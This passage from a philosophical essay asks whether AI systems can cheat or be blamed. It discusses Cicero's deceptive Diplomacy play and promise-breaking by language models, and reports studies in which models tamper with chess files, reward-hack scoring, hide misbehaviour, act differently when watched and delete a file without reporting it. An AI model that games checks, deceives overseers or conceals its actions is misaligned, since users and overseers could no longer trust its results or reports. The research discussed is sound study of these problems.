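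C. Thi Nguyen develops this idea in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He points out that many people take on the aim of winning only for the length of a game, because they value the struggle. A woman who betrays her brother in Diplomacy may badly want his supply centres during the game and have no interest in them afterwards. Her move expresses no ill will towards him, so in Strawson's terms he has nothing to resent, and he may even congratulate her.

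This seems right for ordinary betrayals between people who know the game. A Diplomacy player can accept the risk of deception without knowing which message will deceive him, just as a boxer agrees to be hit without agreeing to each punch. So the North Sea promise was a good move by technical standards, and it probably wronged nobody, whether or not Cicero lied.

But the players' consent has conditions. In an earlier article, "Competition as Cooperation" (2017), Nguyen argued that whether competition is good for everyone involved depends on the design of the game and the habits of the community as well as the players' attitudes. If someone tells a friend that Diplomacy is a gentle game about teamwork and then ruins her in the game's second year, she can reasonably feel mistreated.

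Meta did not tell Cicero's opponents in the league that they were playing against a machine, although the website told its users that it took part in AI research and that some kinds of game included machines. Brown and colleagues say they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known machine differently. In earlier experiments without dialogue, some players had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. After the league, the team told all the players about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

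The second reason counts against assuming that the players consented. If they would have played differently had they known, the information mattered to them, and they didn't agree to let a company conceal that an opponent was an AI just by agreeing to let opponents lie about Belgium. The later study, whose players did know, supports this. They sent Cicero just over twice as many messages as they sent one another, but marked 273 of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 45 of those to one another. The harm in the league was probably slight, and Meta's reasons may have been good enough. But any complaint would be against Meta's researchers, who made the choice and can defend it.

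Cicero also said something false about matters outside the game. After a technical fault had kept it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues suggest that this may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. Cicero probably didn't plan the answer, since its plans covered only moves on the board and its language model imitated what people say.

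A human who invented a girlfriend to excuse a late reply would be telling a small lie, and other players might laugh about it afterwards. If he invented a dying mother to win an ally's sympathy, many would think he had gone too far, because he would be exploiting a kindness that people owe each other outside the game. The boundary isn't always clear. "Meta-gaming" means letting matters outside a game influence how one plays it, and *World Diplomacy Championship 2017 Recap* calls it an unfortunate near-requirement of tournaments. None of this breaks the game's rules the way changing another player's orders would.

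In *AI systems have learned how to deceive humans*, published in The Conversation, Park and colleagues also answer people who consider Cicero harmless by warning that abilities developed for games can end up in deceptive products. That may be a good reason to regulate such research, but it does not show that Cicero wronged England.

### Stepping out of the game

Suppose that halfway through a game, the player representing England writes that he is twelve, has never played before, and is in tears because everyone keeps lying to him. A human playing France can set aside her strategy and consider whether to keep deceiving him. She might call off her attack, explain how the game works, or suggest starting again. If she carries on as before, "it's only a game" is a poor excuse, and her next lie does count as evidence of how much she cares about him.

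She can do this because, as Nguyen describes, she took on the aim of winning for her own reasons, and those reasons can also lead her to give it up. Dennett's grandmaster who throws a game has the same ability. Goff has evidently thought about such matters even in ordinary play, since he says he feels he has failed whenever he has to backstab someone.

Cicero had no aims outside the game. England's message might have changed Cicero's predictions of England's orders, and its language model might have produced a kind reply, but its planner would still have looked for the best orders for France. Cicero could not have decided that the boy mattered more than the game. It is therefore exempt from blame for its deception, for much the same reason that Deep Blue would have been if it had won while a hostage's life was at stake.

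Unlike Deep Blue, Cicero could reply when someone asked it why. In one game it played Austria, agreed not to attack Russia and then attacked. Russia's player asked why, and Cicero said that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to take some easy gains in Turkey and then betray Austria. That is a decent reason, and a human player might well give it. But Bakhtin and colleagues say that their method gave them little control over how Cicero explained its actions. The answer could have matched the planner's predictions, or it could have been what people tend to write when asked that question. Russia's player got a plausible justification but no assurance that this reason had played a part in the attack.

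### General language models at the table

Cicero's designers built it for one game, but general-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave models a written description of the board and let them negotiate and issue orders. To measure reliability, they had each of four models play France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises and another checked them against its next orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash broke 35.2% of its promises on average and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two in between. The rates varied a great deal with what the model had promised:

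| Model | Not to attack | To stay neutral | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were to join attacks, a kind of promise that every model broke often. If Gemini had made the same mix of promises and broken each kind as often as it actually did, it would have broken about 40% of them, so the mix explains only part of the difference between the two models. These rates can't be compared with Cicero's, because Wongkamjan and colleagues measured broken commitments as a share of all messages.

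Duffy and colleagues call the broken promises betrayals and think the pattern suggests that the models understood which promises would hurt their position most if kept. But mistakes could explain some of the pattern. A model can often stay neutral by doing nothing, whereas to support another unit it must write a correct order, and models often got support orders wrong. A player who promises help and then writes the wrong order by mistake has let her ally down, but she hasn't betrayed him. The models' private diaries from the game might help to distinguish betrayals from mistakes, but the measure compared promises only with orders.

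Other results are harder to express as rates. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) mentions an informal Diplomacy project by the company Every, whose organisers called OpenAI's o3 a "Master of Deception". Duffy and colleagues did not track o3's promises, but they found that other players stayed unusually friendly towards it even as its armies grew. In *Age of LLM* (2026), fifteen newer models played 54 matches of a two-player war game with hidden information. They made many diplomatic offers but almost never trusted each other's, and only one peace offer succeeded.

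In another experiment, Duffy and colleagues told a model playing Turkey how to win over its enemies, which were all copies of Mistral-Small. Lying and what the instructions called a "sincere apology" both worked better than appealing to reason or fairness. But the researchers chose both methods, and an apology that a model offers because it was told to is not sincere.

Unlike Cicero, these models could discuss whether a game is worth a child's distress if the twelve-year-old wrote to them, and they could probably do so sensibly. Duffy and colleagues did not test whether such a discussion would affect how a model played. A researcher could test this by sending the boy's message in the middle of a game and checking whether the model's orders changed along with its tone.

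## Language models that tamper with a chess game

Deep Blue and AlphaGo could affect a game only by making moves. In early 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, had general-purpose language models play chess against an opponent they had no real chance of beating. The models could also read and change files on the computer they played on, and some of them used this access to tamper with the game. News reports called this cheating. Critics replied that the models were following the researchers' instruction to win.

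### Palisade's experiment

The opponent was Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human player or any model in the experiment. Palisade told each model that its task was to win against a powerful chess engine, explained how to submit moves and invited it to look around. The model could also run other commands, which allowed it to interfere with the engine or the record of the position. It wrote its thinking in a scratchpad that the researchers could read.

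TIME reported the first results in February 2025. Palisade had run hundreds of trials with each of seven models. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper in 37% of them and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five did not try unless the researchers gave them hints. In a later version of the study, OpenAI's newer o3 tampered in 88% of runs and o1-preview in 36%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet still tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

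These figures are approximate. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that companies often change their models without telling anyone, and o1-preview's rate had already dropped after the preliminary tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the experiment as a reasonable measure of the behaviour in question, but advises caution about how much of that behaviour it covers and whether the results apply elsewhere.

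When o1-preview was losing one game, it wrote that it had to change its approach completely and that its task was to beat the engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the position in its favour, and the engine resigned.

Researchers call this specification gaming, which means meeting the literal wording of a task in a way its author did not intend. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) count an action as specification gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. A model could meet both conditions without understanding that its action was unintended.

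### Two descriptions of the same game

Suppose a woman asks her nephew to get her past level 40 of a puzzle game on her phone. He can't solve it, so he edits the saved game. If she only wanted to see level 41, he has helped her. If she wanted to learn to solve the puzzle, he has misunderstood her, but she never told him to play fair. On one description, Palisade's models were in the nephew's position. Palisade asked them to win and encouraged them to explore a computer that held the game's files. Editing a chess position is also often harmless, such as when a programmer is checking that an engine resigns once it is hopelessly behind.

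The other description is that the model knew the rules of chess, saw that it was losing and cheated. Bernard Suits described a cheat as someone who accepts a game's goal but not its rules. Someone who asks for a win at chess usually means a win by playing chess, and most of the models in the first version of the study seem to have taken the request that way. o3 also kept tampering when Palisade left out the invitation to look around.

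The remark about winning fairly fits both descriptions. o1-preview could hardly have set fairness aside without some idea of fair play, but it may have concluded that nobody was asking it to play fairly. To decide between them, we need to know what happens when someone states the rule, how the models describe their own behaviour, and whether they try to hide it.

### What happens when someone states the rule

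Better wording should solve the problem if bad wording caused it. In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) tested the effect of wording by describing a hopeless game of tic-tac-toe to three models and asking what they would do next. The opponent could win by playing in either bottom corner, and the model could block only one. The description also listed files the model could edit, including the one that held the position. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model chose to edit a file.

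| Added instruction | o1 | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aim to win | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Do anything to succeed | 28 | 62 | 36 |
| Be evil, and aim to win | 11 | 75 | 48 |
| Always find a creative way to win | 63 | 80 | 81 |
| Never consider a losing move | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Without an added instruction, all three models always chose a legal move. They tampered most when the instruction asked for creativity in a position that looked hopeless, an instruction many people would also take as permission. Unexpectedly, the models left the game in more than half of their answers to the last instruction, which fully satisfied its wording and did no harm. Malmqvist recorded only what the models said they would do, so they might behave differently in a real game.

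The wording of the prompt also affects how often models tamper with the chess game. When other researchers reran the experiment and added "Please don't cheat", o3 tampered in 12% of runs instead of 72%, and o1-preview in none instead of 16%.

But some models take shortcuts even when the rule is clear. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 newer models 23 security puzzles, each solved by breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. With no rule against it, the models looked for published solutions online or searched their own computer for the answer in 33.0% of attempts. Calling this cheating is questionable, since the researchers had supplied a web search tool and had not restricted its use. When the researchers told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately and ruled out both shortcuts, the rate fell to 18.6%. When they listed the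 forbidden actions in more detail and warned of monitoring and automatic failure, it fell to 8.5%.

The wording doesn't excuse a model that breaks the rule after reading it. But the last result is harder to interpret, because the researchers had added a threat as well as more detail. Claude Opus 4.8 took shortcuts on 15 of the 23 puzzles with no rule, 2 with the plain rule and none with the threat. A person who hadn't realised that looking things up was forbidden might behave similarly. Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts on 7 puzzles with no rule, 16 with the plain rule and none with the threat, so the threat seems to have mattered more than the rule. Each model attempted each puzzle only once under each instruction, so chance may explain some of these differences.

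The evidence against o3 is stronger in programming. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. When asked to write a very fast program, o3 instead found the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing. On another task, METR used different versions of the prompt, which told o3 to solve the problem as intended, not to cheat, or not to "reward hack" (another name for specification gaming). METR ran each version 20 times, and o3 still planned a shortcut in most runs.

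People who attempted METR's tasks could earn more by scoring well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in this way. The comparison with models is not quite fair, because people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few used them. Even so, the instructions seem to have been clear enough for humans. METR suggests that its tests resemble those that developers use to train models to get high scores. That may be why o3 mostly obeyed an instruction in chess but ignored it in programming.

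### What the models admit and what they hide

METR showed o3 its own plan for the fast program and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered "no" all ten times. But on some other tasks, it consistently answered that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

o3 can sometimes recognise a shortcut that a user would object to. It may not have taken that objection into account when it made the plan, since a model's description of its behaviour need not match what produced it. The question was also only about what the user wanted, not whether the plan was wrong.

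The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked about wrongness more directly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked had tried to take forbidden shortcuts in security tests. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. In some of the other cases, they may have misunderstood the rules. But sometimes a model had considered beforehand whether an action would be cheating and then gone ahead, which fits the second description much better than the first. At other times, a model considered the same question and held back. Often the models did not reason about the shortcut at all.

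A variation on the chess and tic-tac-toe games, in which researchers let models trade points for hints, provides less direct evidence. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro relied on hints more when each one required few points, and tampered more as that number rose. If the models had treated tampering as just another permitted way to win, they would have had little reason to give up points for a hint. They seem to have had some reason to avoid tampering, though it may have been the effort or the risk of failure rather than the unfairness.

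Concealment is better evidence of guilt than an admission under questioning, because people usually have no reason to hide what they believe is allowed. METR found that o3 was open about its methods and even described them in notes inside its programs. It behaved like someone who either thought the shortcuts were acceptable or did not care who knew about them.

A year later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This time there was also concealment, and the incidents OpenAI had reported to METR included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

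In November 2026, peralice tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a tempting shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The sentence didn't state a rule, although it may have hinted that the score wasn't what mattered. Fable 5.2 seems to have taken the shortcut less often because it thought it was being watched. peralice also found that the model gave false descriptions of its own solutions, but calls the findings very tentative.

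### How much models differ

Some models tamper far more than others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models in eight settings, from programming to recording sales, and found the most specification gaming in xAI's Grok 4 and the least in two Claude models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), published in December by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports an even wider gap, with cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

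A model that rarely cheats is not necessarily honest. One version of DeepSeek's R1 never took a shortcut in the security puzzles that Kouremetis and colleagues set, but it never solved more than one of the 23. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection.

Training accounts for part of the difference. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models, each made up of one model before and after developers used trial and error to train it to reason. The later version gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. Ladish told TIME that rewarding models for solving hard problems trains them "to be relentless". In Sandis's terms, this training is a reason why the models tamper, and we can ask developers to justify it. But the training doesn't show whether the models also act for reasons of their own.

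*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with planted loopholes and found that how often a model exploited them in one setting did not predict what it would do in another. The chess tampering rates therefore don't show that some models are cheats by character. People can be inconsistent too, and someone who would never cheat at cards may exaggerate her expenses. Still, a single rate from a single game is weak evidence that the tampering is attributable to a model.

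### Whether cheating needs a victim

o1-preview did not wrong Stockfish, because winning meant nothing to Stockfish. But we sometimes call an act cheating even when it has no victim. A woman who looks under the cards while playing patience alone is cheating, though nobody has grounds to resent it. If she has bet her sister that she can finish the game, her sister does have grounds, because the sister is relying on her to keep to the rules. People who are not opponents can also rely on someone in this way. A medical student who sneaks notes into an exam wrongs her future patients, even if no other student loses a place.

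Organisations that test AI models often use the word "cheating" more loosely than people ordinarily do. The US standards agency NIST does not try to determine whether a model understood, or should have understood, that a solution broke an implicit requirement of the task. AISI uses the word without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. This makes sense if the aim is accurate scores, but it is a technical use of the word. To accuse someone of cheating, we need to think that she could have known the rule applied to her and that somebody was entitled to expect her to follow it.

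By that standard, the tampering in Palisade's experiment probably wronged nobody. The researchers were looking for it and could read the scratchpad, so it didn't deceive them. It could easily have misled someone who wanted to know how well o3 played chess and saw only the result. METR ran into this problem when it estimated the length of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted shortcuts as failures, but more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

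Victims are easier to imagine in other tests than in the chess game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a set of tasks that included summarising a missing article. Claude Sonnet 3.7 detected that the scoring program checked only the format of the answers, then invented a summary. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent assigned to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Anyone who trusted the summary or needed the file would have a complaint that didn't depend on the rules of a game.

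These people were fictional, so nobody was harmed. But a student who cheats by taking notes into a mock exam she believes is real still shows disregard for others. The same could be true of a model if it believed people were depending on it.

### What remains of Dennett's claim

Dennett's claim that cheating is unthinkable to Deep Blue still holds, but it no longer covers every machine that plays chess. o1-preview distinguished winning from winning fairly, and it had the means to win unfairly. The second part of his claim, that an agent restricted to chess has no other way to do wrong, doesn't apply to language models, because they are not restricted to chess.

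The results do not refute Dennett's view that guilt requires more than the ability to cheat. Models that consider whether a shortcut would be cheating, and then don't take it, may be doing something like what his grandmaster does when she decides not to win. Unlike with Deep Blue, there is at least some point in objecting to a model that changes its behaviour when someone states the rule.

o3 is a less promising case, because it may lack the kind of control that Dai doubts AI systems have. In programming, o3 could recognise that a plan was not what the user wanted, and on another task it kept planning shortcuts after METR had told it not to cheat. But it usually obeyed the same instruction in chess, so it doesn't lack control altogether. How much control it has seems to depend on the task.

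Following a rule is also different from understanding why anyone would mind if you broke it. Dennett required HAL to have that sort of understanding, and METR came close to testing for it by telling o3 that its work would help scientists do research with real-world consequences. o3 still planned a shortcut in 14 of 20 runs. A person who did that would owe the scientists an explanation. It is harder to say this of o3, because METR expected the model to see that the scenario was contrived, and o3 may not have believed the scientists existed.

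## The robot taxi and whether a machine can show ill will

The models that tampered with chess games hurt nobody, so it was hard to tell whether they had shown anyone disregard. In *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024) imagine a machine that runs a man over because stopping would cost money. They argue that such a machine would be blameworthy in one ordinary sense of the word.

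Their argument starts from quality of will, the good will, ill will or indifference that an act expresses. They think a machine's conduct can express this too, which would make the machine responsible in the sense of attributability. They use "blame" to mean judging an agent badly and disapproving of what it did, without the anger that often comes with blame. They don't claim the machine would owe anyone a justification or deserve to suffer.

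### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives a taxi and cares only about profit. He has learned that he earns most by driving fast, and that obeying the traffic rules usually helps, except when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would take a lot of time. It is dark, and his passengers are deep in conversation, so nobody will find out. He runs the man over.

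Tesber is a self-driving taxi whose main goal on the road is also to maximise profit. It has learned the same lesson about traffic rules, and it monitors its passengers and surroundings. It detects a man lying in the same lane, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to reach its goal and that nobody will find out, and drives on.

Travis is plainly ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues assume that his indifference to the man is enough to make him blameworthy. If so, anyone who wants to clear Tesber of blame has to find a difference between the two drivers. Altehenger and colleagues spend most of their paper arguing against the obvious suggestion, that a car can be "indifferent" only as a figure of speech.

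### Good will as a kind of desire

They take their account of good will from *In Praise of Desire*, a 2014 book by the philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder. On this account, good will is an intrinsic desire for what is in fact right or good, and ill will is an intrinsic desire for what is in fact wrong or bad. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake.

What counts as good will therefore depends on which moral theory is true. If the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, complete good will is the desire to maximise happiness. Partial good will is the desire for something there is always some moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or avoiding killing. A nurse who simply wants her patients to be out of pain has partial good will, even if she never thinks about ethics. Because the account defines good will by desires,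 it is convenient for discussing machines. Some rival theories say caring about something requires emotions or judgements about what matters, and Altehenger and colleagues don't want to assume that a machine can have either.

Their argument has five steps:

1. If an agent does something because it lacks an intrinsic desire for what is right or good, it is blameworthy for doing it.
2. A machine like Tesber can have intrinsic desires.
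3. Tesber's only intrinsic desire on the road is to maximise profit, so it lacks the desire to avoid killing people, which is a desire for part of what is right.
4. Tesber ran the man over because it lacked that desire.
5. Tesber is therefore blameworthy for running him over.

Tesber shows only a lack of good will. As an example of ill will, they imagine a combat drone whose only desire in battle is to kill people, whether or not those people are legitimate targets. A healthcare robot that acts from a desire to relieve suffering would show good will. They add that if these conclusions are absurd, either this theory of blame or some standard theories of desire must be false.

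To support the second step, they go through four accounts of what a desire is. Arpaly and Schroeder's own account is based on learning. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing her smile sets off a signal in his brain that strengthens the link between her step and his response, so he will probably respond the same way next time. On this account, Louis's desire for people to smile at him consists in his learning system working this way. Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, is similar. If Tesber's software strengthens whatever processes led to a profit, Tesber has an intrinsic desire for profit.

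A second account says that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber's inability to put beliefs into words isn't a good reason to deny that it has them, because the same reasoning would deny desires to infants and to people who have lost their speech. On a third account, a desire is a state whose function is to cause certain behaviour. Evolution or learning gives animals such states, and a designer could give them to a machine. Only the fourth account, which defines desires as dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure, makes it much harder to say that Tesber has desires. Altehenger and colleagues reply that nobody knows which physical systems can have feelings, so even this account doesn't rule out that Tesber has desires.

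The second step seems fairly safe, but it shows less than one might expect, since on the second account even Deep Blue wanted to win at chess. The learning account has an odd consequence for machines that have stopped learning. KataGo's network did not change while it was losing to the ring attack, so winning could not strengthen anything in it, and by Arpaly and Schroeder's definition it wanted nothing. Similarly, if a taxi company froze Tesber's software, Tesber would on this account lose its desire for profit but drive just as before. The argument can avoid this problem by using the second or third account instead.

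### Aims that somebody else installed

Travis presumably became ruthless over the course of his life, whereas engineers gave Tesber its aim. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that this difference matters. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that a person's autonomy depends partly on how she came to have her values. If somebody secretly implanted a murderous desire in a gentle woman overnight, we would hesitate to hold her responsible for acting on it. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot is in her position, because engineers chose its goals and it cannot get rid of them. On their view, a robot with all the other capacities of a moral agent would still lack autonomy.

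In *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, Courtenage (2023) makes a similar argument by comparing machines with companies. He says responsible agents must control what they do, intend it and know what harm will follow. Machines might meet the conditions of intention and knowledge as companies do, so his objection is about control. If X secretly limits Y to actions that will harm Z, Y may still be responsible, because harming Z may be what Y wants. But if X alters Y's mind so that Y cannot conceive of doing anything else, Y is not responsible. The philosopher Robert Kane calls this covert nonconstraining control, in which the victim does what he wants but somebody else has decided what he wants. Courtenage thinks a machine's design controls it in this way permanently.

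People design companies too, but a company's members have wills of their own and can give it new goals. A machine's makers and users are not parts of it. Courtenage does not think a machine could escape its design by choosing at random, either. Someone who throws a die to decide what to do has chosen to follow the result, while a machine's designers make that choice for it. If a machine rewrote its own code, it would still be judging the old code by standards that came from that code.

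Altehenger and colleagues have two replies to Hakli and Mäkelä. The first is that people who worry about manipulation are usually asking whether it would be fair to make the manipulated person suffer, and the robot taxi argument doesn't say that Tesber should suffer. The second is that Travis would be ruthless even if evil neuroscientists had made him so. His history might be a reason to treat him leniently, but it would not make him kinder. They also mention that humans start life with inborn desires and acquire others by learning, much as a machine might.

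The second reply is convincing as far as character goes. Watson said much the same about the man whose squalid upbringing left him cruel. The point about inborn desires is also a problem for Courtenage, because a woman who questions her upbringing starts from values that her upbringing gave her. If that doesn't stop her from being responsible, starting from its design shouldn't by itself stop a machine from being responsible.

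Courtenage partly concedes this. He allows that a machine with a general enough design might have enough freedom to be responsible. His example is a robot whose makers tell it only to make people happy by being happy itself, and to learn how from people it finds to be happy. So it matters how much the machine can reconsider, and Tesber can reconsider very little. It can judge traffic rules, routes and human lives by how they affect profit, but it cannot evaluate whether profit is worth pursuing. A machine with more freedom would still need the capacity for moral judgement that List requires.

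### Could Tesber have cared?

The fourth step of the argument is that Tesber ran the man over because it lacked a desire to avoid killing people. This needs some defence, because not every absence explains an outcome. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that crops may fail because the rains did not come. It would be silly to say that they failed because aliens did not bring eternal life to every creature on Earth, even though the crops would have survived if aliens had. The difference is that it could easily have rained or, as philosophers put it, there are nearby possible worlds in which it rained.

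Altehenger and colleagues say that Tesber could easily have had the desire. Its programmers could have installed it, provided the design was flexible enough, or Tesber could have learned it in the right surroundings. In either case Tesber would have stopped for the man.

They use the same test to explain why toddlers and dogs are not blameworthy. A toddler may also have no desire to avoid killing people, but his biology prevents him from having one, so no nearby possible world contains a toddler with that desire. On this view, the toddler lacks the capacity for good will, while Tesber has the capacity but not the good will. They add that if they are wrong and toddlers are blameworthy, this would be less shocking than it sounds, because this kind of blame doesn't justify punishing anyone.

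But how easily somebody could change an agent is a poor guide to what it can do. Suppose a drug company invents a pill that enables two-year-olds to understand death and to care about not causing it. For any given toddler, there is now a nearby possible world in which he has taken it. But a toddler who shoves his baby brother off a bed without having taken the pill is the same as he would have been before its invention, so his parents have no more reason than before to call him ruthless. They might reasonably be angry with a doctor who promised to give him the pill and forgot.

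Tesber is like the toddler without the pill. Its programmers could easily have made a safer car, which is an excellent reason to criticise them. It would also be strange for Altehenger and colleagues to say that it doesn't matter how Travis became ruthless but does matter how easily engineers could have made Tesber kinder.

We can better tell whether Tesber lacks good will or the capacity for it by asking what it can already represent. Travis knows that the person in front of him will die, and he gives this no weight. Tesber might also represent the man as a person who will die, or it might register only an obstacle of a certain size and a certain chance of a fine for hitting it. The story doesn't settle this, because a car can "detect a man" in either way.

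If Tesber represents only obstacles and fines, it is a mistake to call it indifferent to the man's life, as it would be to call Deep Blue indifferent to a hostage, because neither system represents a person's life. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) accepts that making a machine conform to a norm can improve safety, but denies that the machine thereby understands the norm. A rule that makes Tesber brake for people may therefore make it safer without giving it any concern for them.

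If Tesber represents the man as someone who will die, "indifferent" fits it much better. But a person's indifference normally seems blameworthy partly because she could see that the man's life is a reason to stop. Whether Tesber could see this depends on more than its desires.

### What a wrongdoer has to understand

*On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes two levels of moral agency. At the lower level, an agent can do wrong. To do so, it must be able to act intentionally, out of beliefs, desires and intentions, and must have moral concepts such as wrongness. At the higher level, an agent can also be accountable for the wrong it does, which requires it to be able to understand moral reasons and respond to them.

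A lion that kills a gazelle is below both levels, because it acts intentionally but has no concept of wrong. Lennie, in John Steinbeck's novel *Of Mice and Men*, is between them. He has a serious cognitive impairment and kills without meaning to, but he knows to some extent that he has done something wrong. Semler thinks Lennie's actions are wrong, although Lennie is not responsible for them.

One of Semler's examples of responding to moral reasons is close to the taxi case. Someone can take a quick way home that will injure a bystander or a slower way that will hurt nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the injury, count it as a reason against the quick way, and be able to change his route because of it. Moral understanding requires more, since a person could do all this by following a rulebook. Someone with moral understanding knows why the injury is a reason, and can show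 it by explaining the decision and by dealing sensibly with cases the rulebook leaves out.

Tesber, as described, does not reach even the lower level. It obeys traffic rules because doing so is usually profitable, and breaks them when it isn't. Semler describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that other children will play with him, and would stop if refusing got him more playtime. Neither the toddler nor Tesber is following a moral rule, although both sometimes do what one requires. On this account, Tesber did something terrible when it ran the man over but, like the lion, did not act wrongly.

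Altehenger and colleagues could reply that they are discussing attributability, which doesn't need moral concepts. But Arpaly and Schroeder's original principle is about blame for a *wrong* action, and the simplified version in the robot taxi argument leaves out that condition. If Semler is right about what it takes to act wrongly, Tesber does not meet that condition. Smith would go further and presumably treat "ruthless", like "coward", as a word only for people who are answerable. We might still call Tesber ruthless as we call a dog vicious, to warn people about what it will do.

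Semler also concluded, in January 2025, that no existing AI system had mental states or moral understanding, although language models could already tell moral rules from conventions. Some later models have considered whether a shortcut would be cheating before deciding whether to take it, so they at least use a moral concept in choosing what to do. A taxi run by such a model would be a better candidate for blame than Tesber. If the taxi could explain why a stranger's life matters more than a fare, and usually acted on that explanation, but ran the man over anyway, it would be much harder to say that it lacked the capacity to care.

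### Whether blame requires feelings

Other critics think that no machine could be responsible without consciousness, however well it reasoned. Carissa Véliz, one of the supervisors of Semler's thesis, has argued that algorithms are "moral zombies" because they cannot feel anything. Semler disagrees and goes through the capacities above one by one. Beliefs don't need feelings, because there is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country. A person who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief, and a person who has never been a refugee can still understand why it matters that someone else is one. Feelings help people notice moral reasons and act on them, but there may be other ways to do both.

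This leaves open whether anyone could build an unfeeling machine that understood morality, but those who think it impossible now have to say which capacity the machine would lack.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that we can hold something responsible only if we can conceive of it feeling remorse and of our punishing it. We must also be able to imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed it unjustly. We tell a person's remorse from annoyance at the consequences partly by their face and tone of voice. We could not do this with a machine that looked like a filing cabinet, and Sparrow and Flenady say that no amount of behaviour would show that it really felt anything. They conclude that talk of its remorse would have no clear meaning.

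One difficulty is that we blame companies, which don't have faces. Courtenage points out that people boycott and punish companies while knowing that a company has no experiences. He adds that small children and people with dementia do have experiences, but we don't normally hold them responsible. Sparrow and Flenady might answer that a company has directors, who can look ashamed. But a man whose whole body is paralysed, and who can communicate only by choosing letters on a screen, may be deeply sorry for something he did. They could reasonably reply that we understand him because we know what remorse looks like in other people, but that would make the face a source of evidence about remorse rather than a condition for feeling it.

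Sparrow and Flenady call the details of their own argument controversial. The argument also seems to apply better to some kinds of responsibility than to others. If punishment has to hurt, only something that can be hurt is a suitable target. But we can ask someone for her reasons without making her suffer, and a murderer who feels no remorse still owes his victim's family an answer.

### Managing machines

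If Tesber is exempt from blame, we should presumably treat it like other dangerous equipment. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, recommends this for existing AI. He thinks people will naturally get angry with AI systems, but the right response is what Strawson calls the objective attitude, which means treating someone as a being to manage. Tollon imagines his phone failing just as he is ordering running shoes. He might understandably be furious, but taking revenge on it would make no sense.

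He goes through the three senses of responsibility and finds that machines are exempt from each:

- **Attributability.** A machine cares about nothing, and any values it seems to stand for belong to the people who designed and deployed it.
- **Answerability.** A machine can give a technical explanation of its behaviour but cannot justify it, because a justification appeals to standards outside the system.
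- **Accountability.** Anger at someone is a response to her poor regard for others, and regard is the ability to take their interests into account, which machines lack.

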